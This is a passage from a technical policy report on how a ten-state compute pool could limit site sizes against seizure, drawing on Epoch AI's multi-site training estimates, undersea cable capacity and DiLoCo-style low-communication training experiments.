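Training jobs could grow quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. This spending covers more than training runs, so it is only a rough guide to their growth. Suppose the pool's largest job grows threefold each year, its members still want to finish it in 100 days, and algorithms stay the same.

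| Year | Chips in the pool | Fixed limit: sites needed | Fixed limit: wait for the original job | 10% limit: chips per site | 10% limit: wait for the original job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 10 | 1,000 days | 14,500 | 1,000 days |
| 1 | 435,000 | 30 | 1,000 days | 43,500 | 330 days |
| 2 | 1.3 million | 90 | 1,000 days | 130,000 | 110 days |
| 3 | 3.9 million | 270 | 1,000 days | 390,000 | 37 days |

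Under the fixed limit, a state that seizes one site always needs 1,000 days to repeat the original job of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also keeps falling further behind the pool. By the third year, the delay factor for the pool's newest job is 270, less the efficiency lost by splitting the job among so many sites. The drawback for members is that they have to train across 270 sites.

Under the 10% limit, ten sites are always enough and the delay factor stays at 10. No single host can get close to the pool's newest model in less than 1,000 days. But each site grows with the pool, so in the third year it can train a model of the original size in 37 days.

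Whether to limit a site to a share of the pool or to a fixed number of chips depends on what the members fear. If they mainly want to stop any one member from overtaking the rest, a share is the natural limit, and it still works as the pool grows. If they believe that a model above some capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, they need a fixed number, because a larger pool doesn't make such a model less dangerous. Members with both fears could adopt both limits, though the fixed one would soon be stricter as the pool grew.

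Even under a fixed limit on chips, the wait for a given capability can shrink. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a site of 14,500 chips needs only 37 days in the third year to match the original model, and a site under the 10% limit needs less than a day and a half. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses this problem at a much smaller scale by letting its technical agency lower the monitoring threshold of 16 H100s, and the notes mention eight as a possible figure. *AI breakout time* likewise calls for an authority that can reduce the number of chips anyone may hold, or order the destruction of the strongest permitted models, if better methods leak.

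To keep the wait for the original capability at 1,000 days, the ten states would have to cut their site limit to a third each year, reaching about 540 chips in the third year. A pool that had grown to 3.9 million chips by then would need about 7,300 sites. At 16 bytes per parameter, 540 H100s can hold a model of at most 2.7 trillion parameters for training, with no working space left. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knows, has 2 trillion, so the pool might soon have to divide each copy of its model among several sites.

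## Models of one training run split among distant sites

With hundreds of sites, or even ten, small delays in each exchange can add up to a large splitting loss. The most detailed public estimate of that loss is Epoch AI's October 2025 calculation for a very large run on 23 American data centres. Epoch AI was studying whether a shortage of electricity would hold back AI, not what would happen if governments seized data centres. The ten states can still use the calculation, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who owns the data centres.

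### A run on ten gigawatts

Epoch AI listed 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, or 10 gigawatts in total. It imagined a data centre near each plant and 4,800 km of optical fibre joining them in a ring.

A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws 132 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 10% for other computing equipment and then 35% for cooling and similar overheads, bringing the total to 196 kilowatts per rack. Ten gigawatts can run about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips. With 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, those chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The pool equals about 9.3 million H100s, 64 times the 145,000 that the ten states need for a model of Grok 4's size.

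Epoch AI chose a mixture-of-experts model for this run, with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses only 4 trillion. Training it on 2,000 trillion tokens takes 6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion operations, or 4.8 × 10²⁸. This design makes the job harder to split, because the computing time depends on the 4 trillion parameters that each token uses, while the sites have to exchange a gradient for all 72 trillion.

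Epoch AI treats the whole run as pre-training, which it considers the worst case. In practice, developers would spend much of the compute on generating synthetic data and on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many trial answers and learns from their scores. Separate sites can produce trial answers with little communication between them.

### The time for one step

The length of a step follows from the deadline and the batch size:

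time per step = training time × tokens per batch / total tokens

The run trains on 2,000 trillion tokens over 100 days. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, that is 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Larger batches mean fewer and longer steps, so the sites exchange gradients less often. Batch size is therefore the most important assumption, and it is also the least certain.

Epoch AI took it from Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, who trained about 400 small models and measured how many more tokens a model needs to reach the same error when the batches are larger. Their results fit the formula

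tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch / critical batch)

At the critical batch, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens. Doubling the batch from there raises the number of tokens by half and cuts the number of steps by only a quarter. Bergsma and colleagues also found that the critical batch grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data:

critical batch = 0.0471 × tokens^0.462, counted in sequences of 2,048 tokens

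For 2,000 trillion tokens, this gives the 1.1 billion that Epoch AI uses.

Epoch AI's estimate may leave out a drawback of such a large batch. By the first formula, a run with a tenth of that batch would reach the same error with 45% fewer tokens. If a single campus could train that way and a split pool could not, the loss from splitting would be far above 5%. A campus probably couldn't fully benefit from the smaller batch, because a batch of 1.1 billion tokens gives each of 3.7 million chips only 300 tokens, and engineers would struggle to keep the chips busy with 30 each.

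The second formula is also applied far beyond its evidence. The longest run by Bergsma and colleagues used 549 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's run is about 3,600 times longer. Bergsma and colleagues cite another team's formula for its very similar exponent, but that formula would give 1.8 billion tokens instead of 1.1 billion. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares four formulas for a related quantity, the batch size that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data. At 2,000 trillion tokens of data, their results range from 45 million to 2.9 billion tokens.

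The critical batch size may even have a ceiling. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, continued their training with ever larger batches, and recorded the batch size at which the error began to worsen. This critical size rose quickly at first and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The formula of Bergsma and colleagues gives a fairly similar figure, 27 million, for a run of the same length (600 billion tokens). The two studies disagree about much longer runs, and Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pattern they measured would produce square-root growth.

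Developers' practice fits a growing batch better than a ceiling of 17 million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 33 trillion tokens, with batches of up to 94 million tokens. The formula gives a critical batch of 170 million tokens for that run and 117 million for DeepSeek v3, so DeepSeek used a little over half the critical batch both times. The same fraction in Epoch AI's run would be about 620 million tokens, with steps of 2.7 seconds. DeepSeek also used Muon, a newer method for calculating updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon still trains well at much larger batches than the standard method does, so the practical limit may rise.

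### The time for one synchronisation

In Epoch AI's design, each site adds up the gradient from its own share of the batch and splits it into 23 pieces. The pieces travel round the ring in both directions, and each site adds its own values to them along the way. When the two partial sums of a piece meet, the site there completes the total and sends it to all the others. The exchange takes as long as one trip round the ring, and each link carries about one full gradient in each direction.

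time per synchronisation = ring length × 5 microseconds per km + parameters × 16 bits / bandwidth

The first term is 24 milliseconds for 4,800 km, and the switches at the 23 sites add less than 1 millisecond. The second depends on the bandwidth of the links. Epoch AI aimed for 250 milliseconds, about 5% of a step, and chose a bandwidth to meet that target. A gradient of 72 trillion values at 16 bits each is about 1,150 terabits, so a link of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second carries it in 190 milliseconds. The total is about 220 milliseconds.

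If the chips were idle during synchronisation, the 100-day run would take at most 105 days. Overlapping communication with computation can shorten this, because the backward pass computes the gradients for the last layers first, and the sites can start sending those while they compute the rest.

On land, this bandwidth is cheap. Digging costs about $53,000 per kilometre, and the 120 pairs of fibres add $6,700. The ring costs $290 million and the switches $120 million, for a total of $410 million. Epoch AI puts the construction of the data centres at $90 billion and the racks at another $150 billion. The network estimate leaves some things out, including the transceivers, which Epoch AI does not price separately. Each link needs 7,500 optical channels with a transceiver at both ends, or 345,000 transceivers round the ring. At a guess of $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, which is four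 times as much as the rest of the network but under 2% of the cost of building the data centres.

According to *GeoPipe* (2025), dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centres are still impractical because they cost too much and use their bandwidth inefficiently. The links in Epoch AI's ring would indeed be idle for most of every step. Whether such a network costs too much depends on the size of the pool. At Epoch AI's prices, the ten states' 145,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $2.4 billion and a 30,000 km trench would add $1.6 billion, so a pool that small has to use existing fibre.

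### Sites on different continents

The table changes Epoch AI's assumptions by placing the sites in different countries or using a smaller batch. The results are rough arithmetic based on Epoch AI's model, and Epoch AI did not publish them. They assume that computing and sending data never overlap, that each link carries only this job's traffic, and that the run still uses 2,000 trillion tokens.

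| Assumption changed | Computing per step | Synchronisation per step | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 105 days |
| Ring of 30,000 km | 4.8 seconds | 0.34 seconds | 107 days |
| Links of 480 terabits per second | 4.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 151 days |
| Links of 200 terabits per second | 4.8 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 222 days |
| Links of 200 terabits per second, model of 2 trillion parameters | 4.8 seconds | 0.18 seconds | 104 days |
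| Batch of 620 million tokens | 2.7 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 108 days |
| Batch of 94 million tokens | 0.41 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 153 days |
| Batch of 17 million tokens | 0.07 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 400 days |

Distance alone costs little. A ring of 30,000 km, long enough to link several continents, has a latency of 150 milliseconds and adds less than three days to the run. The capacity of ocean cables is a much bigger problem. A cable like MAREA, with 200 terabits per second, needs 5.8 seconds to carry the gradient, which is longer than the step itself. Even if sending and computing overlapped perfectly, the run would take 121 days. Doubling the batch wouldn't help either, since the extra tokens would cost more time than the rarer exchanges saved. A gradient of 2 trillion values crosses the same cable in 0.16 seconds, plus latency, so a model of that size would hardly suffer. (That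 row assumes a smaller pool, whose steps still take 4.8 seconds.)

Newer cables narrow the gap but do not close it. Data Center Dynamics describes Anjana, Meta's cable from South Carolina to Spain, as having 24 fibre pairs of 20 terabits per second each. It would take 13 such cables to match one of Epoch AI's links, and a ring through two continents crosses the ocean twice, so it would need 26. In *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026*, TeleGeography expected nearly 40 submarine cables to enter service that year, at a total cost of about $6 billion. At that average price, 26 cables would cost about $4 billion, and probably more, because the average includes many cables shorter than an ocean crossing. A project with $240 billion of buildings and racks could afford that, but it would need about two-thirds as many cables as were expected to enter service worldwide in a record year.

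If the critical batch size stops growing at 17 million tokens, more spending can't solve the problem. Each step would take only 73 milliseconds of computing. The latency of a 30,000 km ring is twice that, so the run would take three times as long even with unlimited bandwidth.

The ten states' smaller run is easier to split than Epoch AI's because its gradient is smaller and its steps are longer. If the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has the same proportions as Epoch AI's, the model has 7.3 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 410 billion, and trains on 200 trillion tokens in 100 days. The formula gives a batch of about 390 million tokens, and a step takes 17 seconds. With links of 200 terabits per second in a 30,000 km ring, synchronisation adds 0.74 seconds to each step, which lengthens the run by 4.4%.

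If the states could get only one of Anjana's fibre pairs for each crossing, synchronisation would take 6 seconds and add as much as 36%, though overlapping it with the backward pass would avoid some of that. *Anjana Is Ready* (2025), a trade blog post, quotes $6,800 a month for 100 gigabits per second between the eastern United States and Spain or France. At that rate, 20 terabits per second would cost $1.4 million a month, and 200 terabits per second would cost $14 million. Finding an owner willing to give up so much of a cable is a bigger obstacle than the price.

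Undersea links may also have higher error rates. Epoch AI assumes at most one wrong bit in 10¹⁵, while the same blog's *SubOptic 2025 Conference* (2025) gives the standard for a reliable undersea network as one in 10¹² or better. At exactly one in 10¹², the ten states' gradient would pick up more than 100 errors on a link, and some data would have to be resent across the ocean in nearly every step. Resending it would add about 60 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a 17-second step.

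### What one of the sites could do alone

The largest of Epoch AI's 23 sites has 779 megawatts, or 8% of the pool. Its delay factor is about 12, so a government that seized it would need three and a half years to repeat the whole run. But in 100 days the site could perform 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times the total used to train Grok 4. It could match that total in two weeks and reach the treaty drafts' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 40 minutes.

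Some of the 23 sites are also too close together to count as separate. According to Epoch AI's coordinates, two of the plants in New Jersey, with a combined 895 megawatts, are about a kilometre apart, and two in Georgia are even closer. The whole ring is in the United States, so one government could seize all of it. A pool that wanted a delay factor of 12 from this design would need to spread the sites over many host states.

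Using more, smaller sites would not slow synchronisation much. In a ring, each link carries about one gradient whether there are 23 sites or 100, and each extra stop adds only 28 microseconds. Epoch AI expects these delays to matter only with thousands of sites. Members would have to limit each site to about 1% of the pool, or 100 megawatts, to prevent any site from repeating Grok 4's run within 100 days. The cost would be mainly for equipment, since each site needs about $5 million of switches.

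### How small a site can be

With data parallelism between sites, each site needs at least enough memory for one full copy of the model, at 16 bytes per parameter. A model the size of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model needs 320 H100s, and the ten states' model of 7.3 trillion parameters needs about 1,500. The 16 bytes cover only the memory use that stays fixed during training. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training performance, adds a dynamic part, which includes the intermediate results of each layer. If the dynamic part were as large as the fixed part, each of the ten states' sites would need about 3,000 chips. Their pool of 145,000 chips could then be split among at most 48 sites, with a delay factor of up to 48.

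This bound loosens as jobs grow. If developers increase training data in proportion to model size, a model twice as large needs twice the memory but four times the compute. Epoch AI's pool could hold several hundred copies of its 72-trillion-parameter model.

Network ports can require a larger minimum site than memory does. Each site in the ring has two links of 6 petabits per second. At 28.8 terabits per second per rack, driving both links takes about 420 racks, or some 76,000 H100-equivalents, roughly five times the memory bound. Epoch AI notes that separate network devices could add up the gradients and halve the load on the racks, so a pool could use smaller sites by buying more network equipment.

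Sites too small to hold a full copy of the model could use pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds some of the model's layers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that some developers have tried this over the internet. The method becomes more practical as models get larger, because traffic between layers grows in proportion to the model's width, while the computing in each layer grows with the square of the width. If Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model had a width of 32,768, the token values crossing one boundary between sites would amount to about 580 terabits each way per step, half as much as the gradient. No host would have the whole model on its territory, but one slow site would hold up all the others.

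### Training over the ordinary internet

Most of the December 2025 analysis covers a more extreme case, in which thousands of small data centres or home users pool their spare chips over ordinary connections. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second. If the participants exchanged full gradients after every step, each of DeepSeek v3's 235,000 updates would need eight days of transmission, and training would take 5,000 years.

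Developers avoid this mainly by synchronising only after many steps, as in DiLoCo, and by compressing what they send. Both can make the model worse. From published experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy of the model to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 copies would need six times the compute of a centralised run. On the same curve, ten sites would need about 1.6 times the compute and 500 sites about 3.4 times. Ten states with good cables can do much better by synchronising at every step, with an overhead of about 4%.

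Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible but unlikely this decade, mostly because nobody will gather enough chips. The largest pre-training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used by the largest runs in data centres. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI compares these runs with two other networks of volunteers or small investors. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The $30 billion invested in Bitcoin mining would buy an AI data centre capable of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

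These figures are reassuring for a regime meant to limit only frontier models, but much less reassuring for the treaty drafts. The drafts' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than twice the compute of the largest internet run in Epoch AI's analysis. At 20-fold annual growth, internet runs would pass that ceiling within about two months.

### Failures, permits and other costs

Epoch AI assumes that engineers have solved coordination inside each data centre and that all 23 sites are always available. Its arithmetic shows that the links could carry the data in time, but it can't show how often a real run would stop, whether 3.7 million chips would sustain 30% utilisation, or how good a model would be after training at a batch size that nobody has tried. Answering those questions requires experiments and large runs.

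Epoch AI names several difficulties that its formulas leave out. Long links add points of failure, and engineers have to coordinate backups, scheduling and synchronisation across many sites. Suppose each site is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. The ten states' sites would then all be available at once 90% of the time, Epoch AI's 23 sites 79% of the time, and a pool of 500 sites less than 1% of the time. With ten sites, a run that stopped whenever one was down would lose 10% of its time, more than twice what it loses to synchronisation. If the remaining sites could carry on, the pool would lose only about 1% of its work.

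A training run seems able to continue when a site drops out, at least at small scale. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a run on three supercomputers with different hardware and separate queues for computing time. Sites left the run four times, and the software reassigned their unfinished data without losing any or using any twice. However, the model was tiny, the sites synchronised rarely, and the result was clearly worse than a model trained at a single site, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.7 against 28.2. For the ten states, software of this kind would also prevent any host from stopping the sanctioned job by withdrawing its site.

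States would also lack a single owner who could settle technical disputes. *Agora* (2026), which presents a system for training over the internet, says that ordinary large-scale training assumes fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one operator. A pool that combined existing national facilities might meet none of these conditions. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes how firewalls and incompatible software hinder institutions that share chips. The ten states could avoid some of these problems by buying the same equipment and appointing one operator, but that operator's staff would need access to every site.

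Permits are another obstacle. Epoch AI expects them to be complicated for fibre that crosses American state lines, and each data centre needs local approval, skilled workers and materials. A pool spread over ten countries would also have to deal with ten national governments.

The drawback that is hardest to estimate comes from future training methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse is not true. Epoch AI considers current trends favourable to distant sites, because synthetic data and reinforcement learning need less communication, but it warns that a new method could reverse this. If the best way to train a model depended on constant exchange between all the chips, the ten states could not use it across their pool. A host state that had seized its site could still use the method there, and the delay factor would shrink.

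For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to split a run only when they can't get enough power in one place. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that companies still plan several multi-gigawatt data centres by 2030, even though training across sites is becoming more feasible. Splitting makes power easier to get, because utilities would rather supply several moderate loads than one very large one, and American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. The ten states would gain little from this, because a site of 14,500 H100-equivalents draws only about 16 megawatts, so they would be accepting the drawbacks of splitting almost entirely for security.

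## Experiments with training that synchronises rarely

The ten states need a large share of an ocean cable's capacity to synchronise after every step. Low-communication training needs far less, but it usually produces a slightly worse model, and the loss in quality grows with the number of copies that train separately. If every site trains its own copy, a lower limit on the size of each site means more copies, so the limit's effect on the model depends on how fast quality falls as copies are added.

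### How DiLoCo works

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) in 2023. It trains M copies of a model, one at each site, in rounds of H steps. In the standard form that Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out, a round goes like this:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
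2. Site m takes H ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own data and ends with its own parameters, θₘ. Each site processes 1/M of every batch, so in the ten states' run a site would get 39 million of the 390 million tokens per step.
3. Each site calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and sends this difference out.
4. The sites average the differences and use the average, Δ, to make one outer update to θ. The next round starts from the result.

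The average is simply

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

If the outer update only subtracted Δ from θ, the new shared model would be the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which means that it keeps a running total of the differences from earlier rounds, with older ones fading away:

running total = 0.9 × previous running total + Δ

new θ = θ − 0.7 × running total

The two constants are typical settings. DiLoCo uses a refinement of this rule called Nesterov momentum. Movements in the same direction from round to round build up in the running total, while random ones tend to cancel.

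Each difference contains one number per parameter, as a gradient does, but the sites send it once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. On a cable of 200 terabits per second, each exchange for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model takes 5.8 seconds. If each step takes 4.8 seconds and the sites exchange differences every 100 steps, the exchanges add 1.2% to the run. It would take about 101 days, compared with 222 if the sites exchanged data at every step. These figures don't account for any loss of quality from synchronising less often.

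### How the error grows with the number of copies

Charles and colleagues, a Google team that includes Douillard, trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies of each. They set H to 30 and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination. They compared the prediction error on unseen text with that of ordinary data parallelism on the same number of tokens.

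Two groups outside Google have since run similar comparisons, as baselines for their own variants of DiLoCo. In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 134-million-parameter model with up to 16 copies. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. The table shows how much higher the error was than with ordinary training. The last two rows are calculated from the published results.

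| Experiment | Parameters | H | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 180 million | 30 | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | – |
| Charles and colleagues | 550 million | 30 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | – |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 30 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | – |
| Kopyshevskiy and colleagues | 134 million | 30 | +0.2% | +0.9% | +3.2% | +7.1% |
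| Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 100 | – | – | +2.2% | +5.2% |

In every row, the extra error at least doubles when the number of copies goes from four to eight or from eight to 16. The extra error is smaller for larger models. From their results, Charles and colleagues predicted that training with two copies would do better than ordinary training above several billion parameters, and their runs with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed this.

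DiLoCo can beat ordinary training because its outer update helps even when there is nothing to synchronise. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo with a single copy of the model had a lower error than ordinary training at every size, by 0.4% at 2.4 billion parameters. A government that seized one site could also train this way. At this size, eight copies are 1.1% worse than ordinary training but about 1.5% worse than single-copy DiLoCo, the best method available to that government.

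Undoing even these small increases in error takes considerable compute, because large models improve little with more of it. When Charles and colleagues went from 1.3 billion to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary training, they used 3.4 times as much compute and error fell by 5.4%. At that rate, a pool with eight copies would need about 1.26 times the compute to offset a 1.1% increase in error. The same calculation gives 1.34 times for their model of 1.3 billion parameters.

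Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues also trained their model on 30 billion tokens, and the extra error with eight copies fell from 2.2% to 1.6%. The lower figure is equivalent to needing about 1.35 times the compute, very close to Google's result for a model of similar size. Both results are somewhat better than Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 times for eight copies.

The results are much worse with 16 copies. By the same conversion, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens needs about 1.5 times the compute with eight copies and 2.6 times with 16. If a pool uses extra compute to make up for the loss in model quality, its delay factor is the number of sites divided by this multiple. Going from eight sites to 16 would then raise the delay factor only from a little over 5 to a little over 6, so members would have twice as many sites to inspect but hardly any more time to respond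 to a seizure.

The curve is probably less steep in a well-run job. Neither group outside Google retuned its learning rates when it increased the number of copies, although the best settings change with that number. The copies in these tests also used very small batches. In the 16-copy run by Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, each copy processed about 8,000 tokens per step, against 39 million at each of the ten states' sites. But small batches can't be the whole explanation. When Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues doubled the total batch so that each of 16 copies kept its former share, the extra error was still 4.8%.

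In experiments of this size, differences of a few tenths of a percent, like those in the table, may be due to chance. The same researchers ran ordinary training with the same total batch on eight chips and on 16. The results should have been nearly the same, but the errors differed by 0.6%.

### Why more copies make the model worse

The usual explanation for the damage from synchronising rarely is that copies drift apart when they train alone, and their average may be worse than a model trained on all the data. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, point out that some of the damage occurs in the first step, before any copy could have drifted.

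The cause is the inner optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. Common inner optimisers rescale the gradient before using it. Suppose two copies calculate gradients of +3 and −1 for the same parameter. Ordinary training averages them to +1 and moves the parameter accordingly. If each copy first rescales its own gradient to a standard size, the gradients become +1 and −1, which average to zero, so the parameter doesn't move.

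Belilovsky and colleagues split the error of a DiLoCo round into two parts. For any direction in which the parameters can move,

expected squared error = (average deviation)² + variance of the noise

The deviation is the gap between where the copies go on average and where ordinary training would have gone. If the copies train on the same kind of data, they all deviate in the same way, so averaging them doesn't remove the deviation. Averaging does reduce the noise, but adding copies also makes each copy's batches smaller, which makes each copy noisier. The paper reports that in the noisiest direction, the noise generally matters more than the deviation.

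This suggests choosing an optimiser that spreads the noise evenly across directions, since that minimises the noise in the worst direction for a given total. Two recent optimisers, SOAP and SPlus, come close to this. With 96 copies, they cut the degradation relative to ordinary training by up to 6% compared with earlier methods. If that figure is in percentage points of error, the earlier methods lost at least that much relative to ordinary training at 96 copies, and recovering it would take several times the compute at the rates above.

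Adam, the optimiser in most DiLoCo experiments, can also be corrected with little extra compute. It keeps a running estimate of the usual size of each gradient entry. When more copies share a batch, each copy processes fewer tokens per step, so the estimate should cover more steps. With this correction, a variant that uses Adam can outperform one whose optimiser needs much more compute.

Belilovsky and colleagues still describe it as well established that, with a fixed number of tokens, quality falls as more copies of the model are used. But they find that results with infrequent synchronisation improve relative to ordinary training as models and data grow. This agrees with Google's results, although at least three of the four researchers helped develop earlier DiLoCo variants.

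### Choosing the interval

A longer interval (H) between synchronisations reduces traffic but gives the copies more time to drift. When Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tested four copies, the error was almost the same for every H from 10 to 30 and about 2% higher at 75. It was also higher at 5, which drift alone would not explain. They kept the other settings constant, and these may have suited longer intervals better.

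Much longer intervals seriously harmed the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With eight copies, the extra error rose from 2.2% at H = 100 to 9% at H = 500 and 17% at H = 1,000. That run had only about 19,000 steps, so the copies synchronised 19 times at the longest interval. The ten states' run has about 510,000 steps and would synchronise 5,100 times at H = 100, so these results may overstate the harm to that run. However, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that an interval of 1,000 barely harmed a model of 160 million parameters but clearly harmed one of 600 million. Larger models may cope better with more copies but worse with long intervals.

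The ten states do not need long intervals between synchronisations. Each synchronisation in their 30,000 km ring takes 0.74 seconds, and at H = 30 this would add less than 0.2% to the run. Even for Epoch AI's much larger model, synchronisation would take only 4% of the training time at H = 30 on a 200-terabit cable. Very long intervals are useful mainly for people who train over home or office connections.

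### Sending data while the chips work

Plain DiLoCo leaves the cable idle for most of the round, then uses its full capacity at once. Streaming DiLoCo, which a Google group published in 2025, divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. This lowers the peak load and lets the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. The copies of the model therefore receive updates that are a few steps old, but the group reported little harm from delays of up to about five steps.

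*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) extended this so that no copy has to wait for another. Each copy, called a learner, sends its fragments to a central program, the syncer. The syncer can update the shared model as soon as one learner has reported, though it allows a short grace period for others to join. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. A learner that has fallen behind picks up the missed updates when it returns.

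In most of the tests, the team used 24 fragments and sent each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. On that schedule, the ten states' model of 7.3 trillion parameters would need a steady 290 gigabits per second on each link. Three ordinary 100-gigabit leases would cover that, for about $20,000 a month at the price quoted for Anjana. One lease would be enough with 4-bit numbers, which the team found raised the error by only 0.09%. Using 2-bit numbers raised the error by 32%, which was too much. Training that needs so little bandwidth would also undermine an interconnect limit, an enforced ceiling on the data that may pass between groups of chips.

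The team also tested the method across real distant sites, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four parts of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Steps took about as long as when all eight were in the same data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because the test had no extra bandwidth reserved for it and a large project would. It reported the run's speed but not the model's quality.

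Adding learners reduced performance less than it did with plain DiLoCo. On text tests, a model of 2 billion parameters scored 55.1, 55.9, 54.4 and 54.5 with two, four, eight and 16 learners, compared with 55.1 for ordinary training. On image tests, it scored between 36.8 and 37.6 with up to eight learners and 33.6 with 16, compared with 38.2 for ordinary training.

Part of the improvement came from a better way to combine the differences. The team noticed that different learners' differences point in almost unrelated directions, so the plain average of M of them is about 1/√M as long as each one. With 16 learners, the shared model moves about a quarter as far as any learner did. The team therefore averaged the lengths and the directions separately, which raised the image score from 28.2 to 33.6 and the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 with 16 learners.

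Decoupling the copies also reduces the work lost when chips fail. The team simulated 150,000 chips, close to the size of the ten states' pool, and assumed that each chip fails once a year. Eight learners did useful work 98% of the time, compared with 88% for a single job that shrinks when chips fail and then grows again. That could recover part of the compute lost to lower quality, but a seized site would get a similar benefit, because a job on fewer chips is interrupted less often.

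Training also worked on mixed equipment. The team combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest, and added random variation in speed. When all the learners waited for the slowest, the chips were busy 84% of the time. Letting the fast learners continue, with a grace period for the slow ones, kept all the chips busy and gave similar scores. Without the grace period, the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. States that pool existing national facilities would have to set details such as the grace period carefully.

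The design has security drawbacks. A learner never has to wait for the others, so a host that seizes its site can let the training continue. The members would also have to decide where to put the syncer, which holds the entire shared model.

### Slower links and longer delays

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, worked with far slower connections. They calculated that three clusters would need 1.18 hours to exchange the differences for a model of 100 billion parameters at 1 gigabit per second. Training for 500 steps of one second each takes about eight minutes, so the chips would be idle most of the time even if the clusters synchronised only once every 500 steps.

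Their method therefore compresses the differences heavily and sends them throughout the next round, so each outer update uses information that is one round old. They report training a model of 107 billion parameters over 1-gigabit links, 357 times faster than with ordinary synchronisation and with "negligible degradation". Nobody would choose to synchronise such a model at every step over links that slow, so the speedup is little help to the ten states in judging how a split job compares with one in a single building.

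Other experiments suggest that a delay of a whole round is harmful. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tested a simple version of the delay without the compression. With four copies, the error was about 5% higher than with plain DiLoCo at both 134 million and 500 million parameters. Their own method, LACCO, avoids the delay by alternating between two versions of the model, so the sites can exchange data for one while training the other. At 500 million parameters, it came within 0.2% of both plain DiLoCo and ordinary training.

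On links of 0.5 gigabits per second, LACCO cut a round from 101 seconds to 54. At 5 gigabits per second, it saved only 7%. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research, who have public training over home connections in mind, also accept a slightly worse model in return for less waiting. A pool with leased cables spends little time waiting. If synchronisation takes up 1% of its time, a method that raises the error by even 0.2% may well not be worth using.

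### What the finished models can do

Prediction error is easy to measure, but states would build a model for what it can do. A method could reach the same prediction error as ordinary training and still produce a model that responds badly to later training, such as practice at answering questions.

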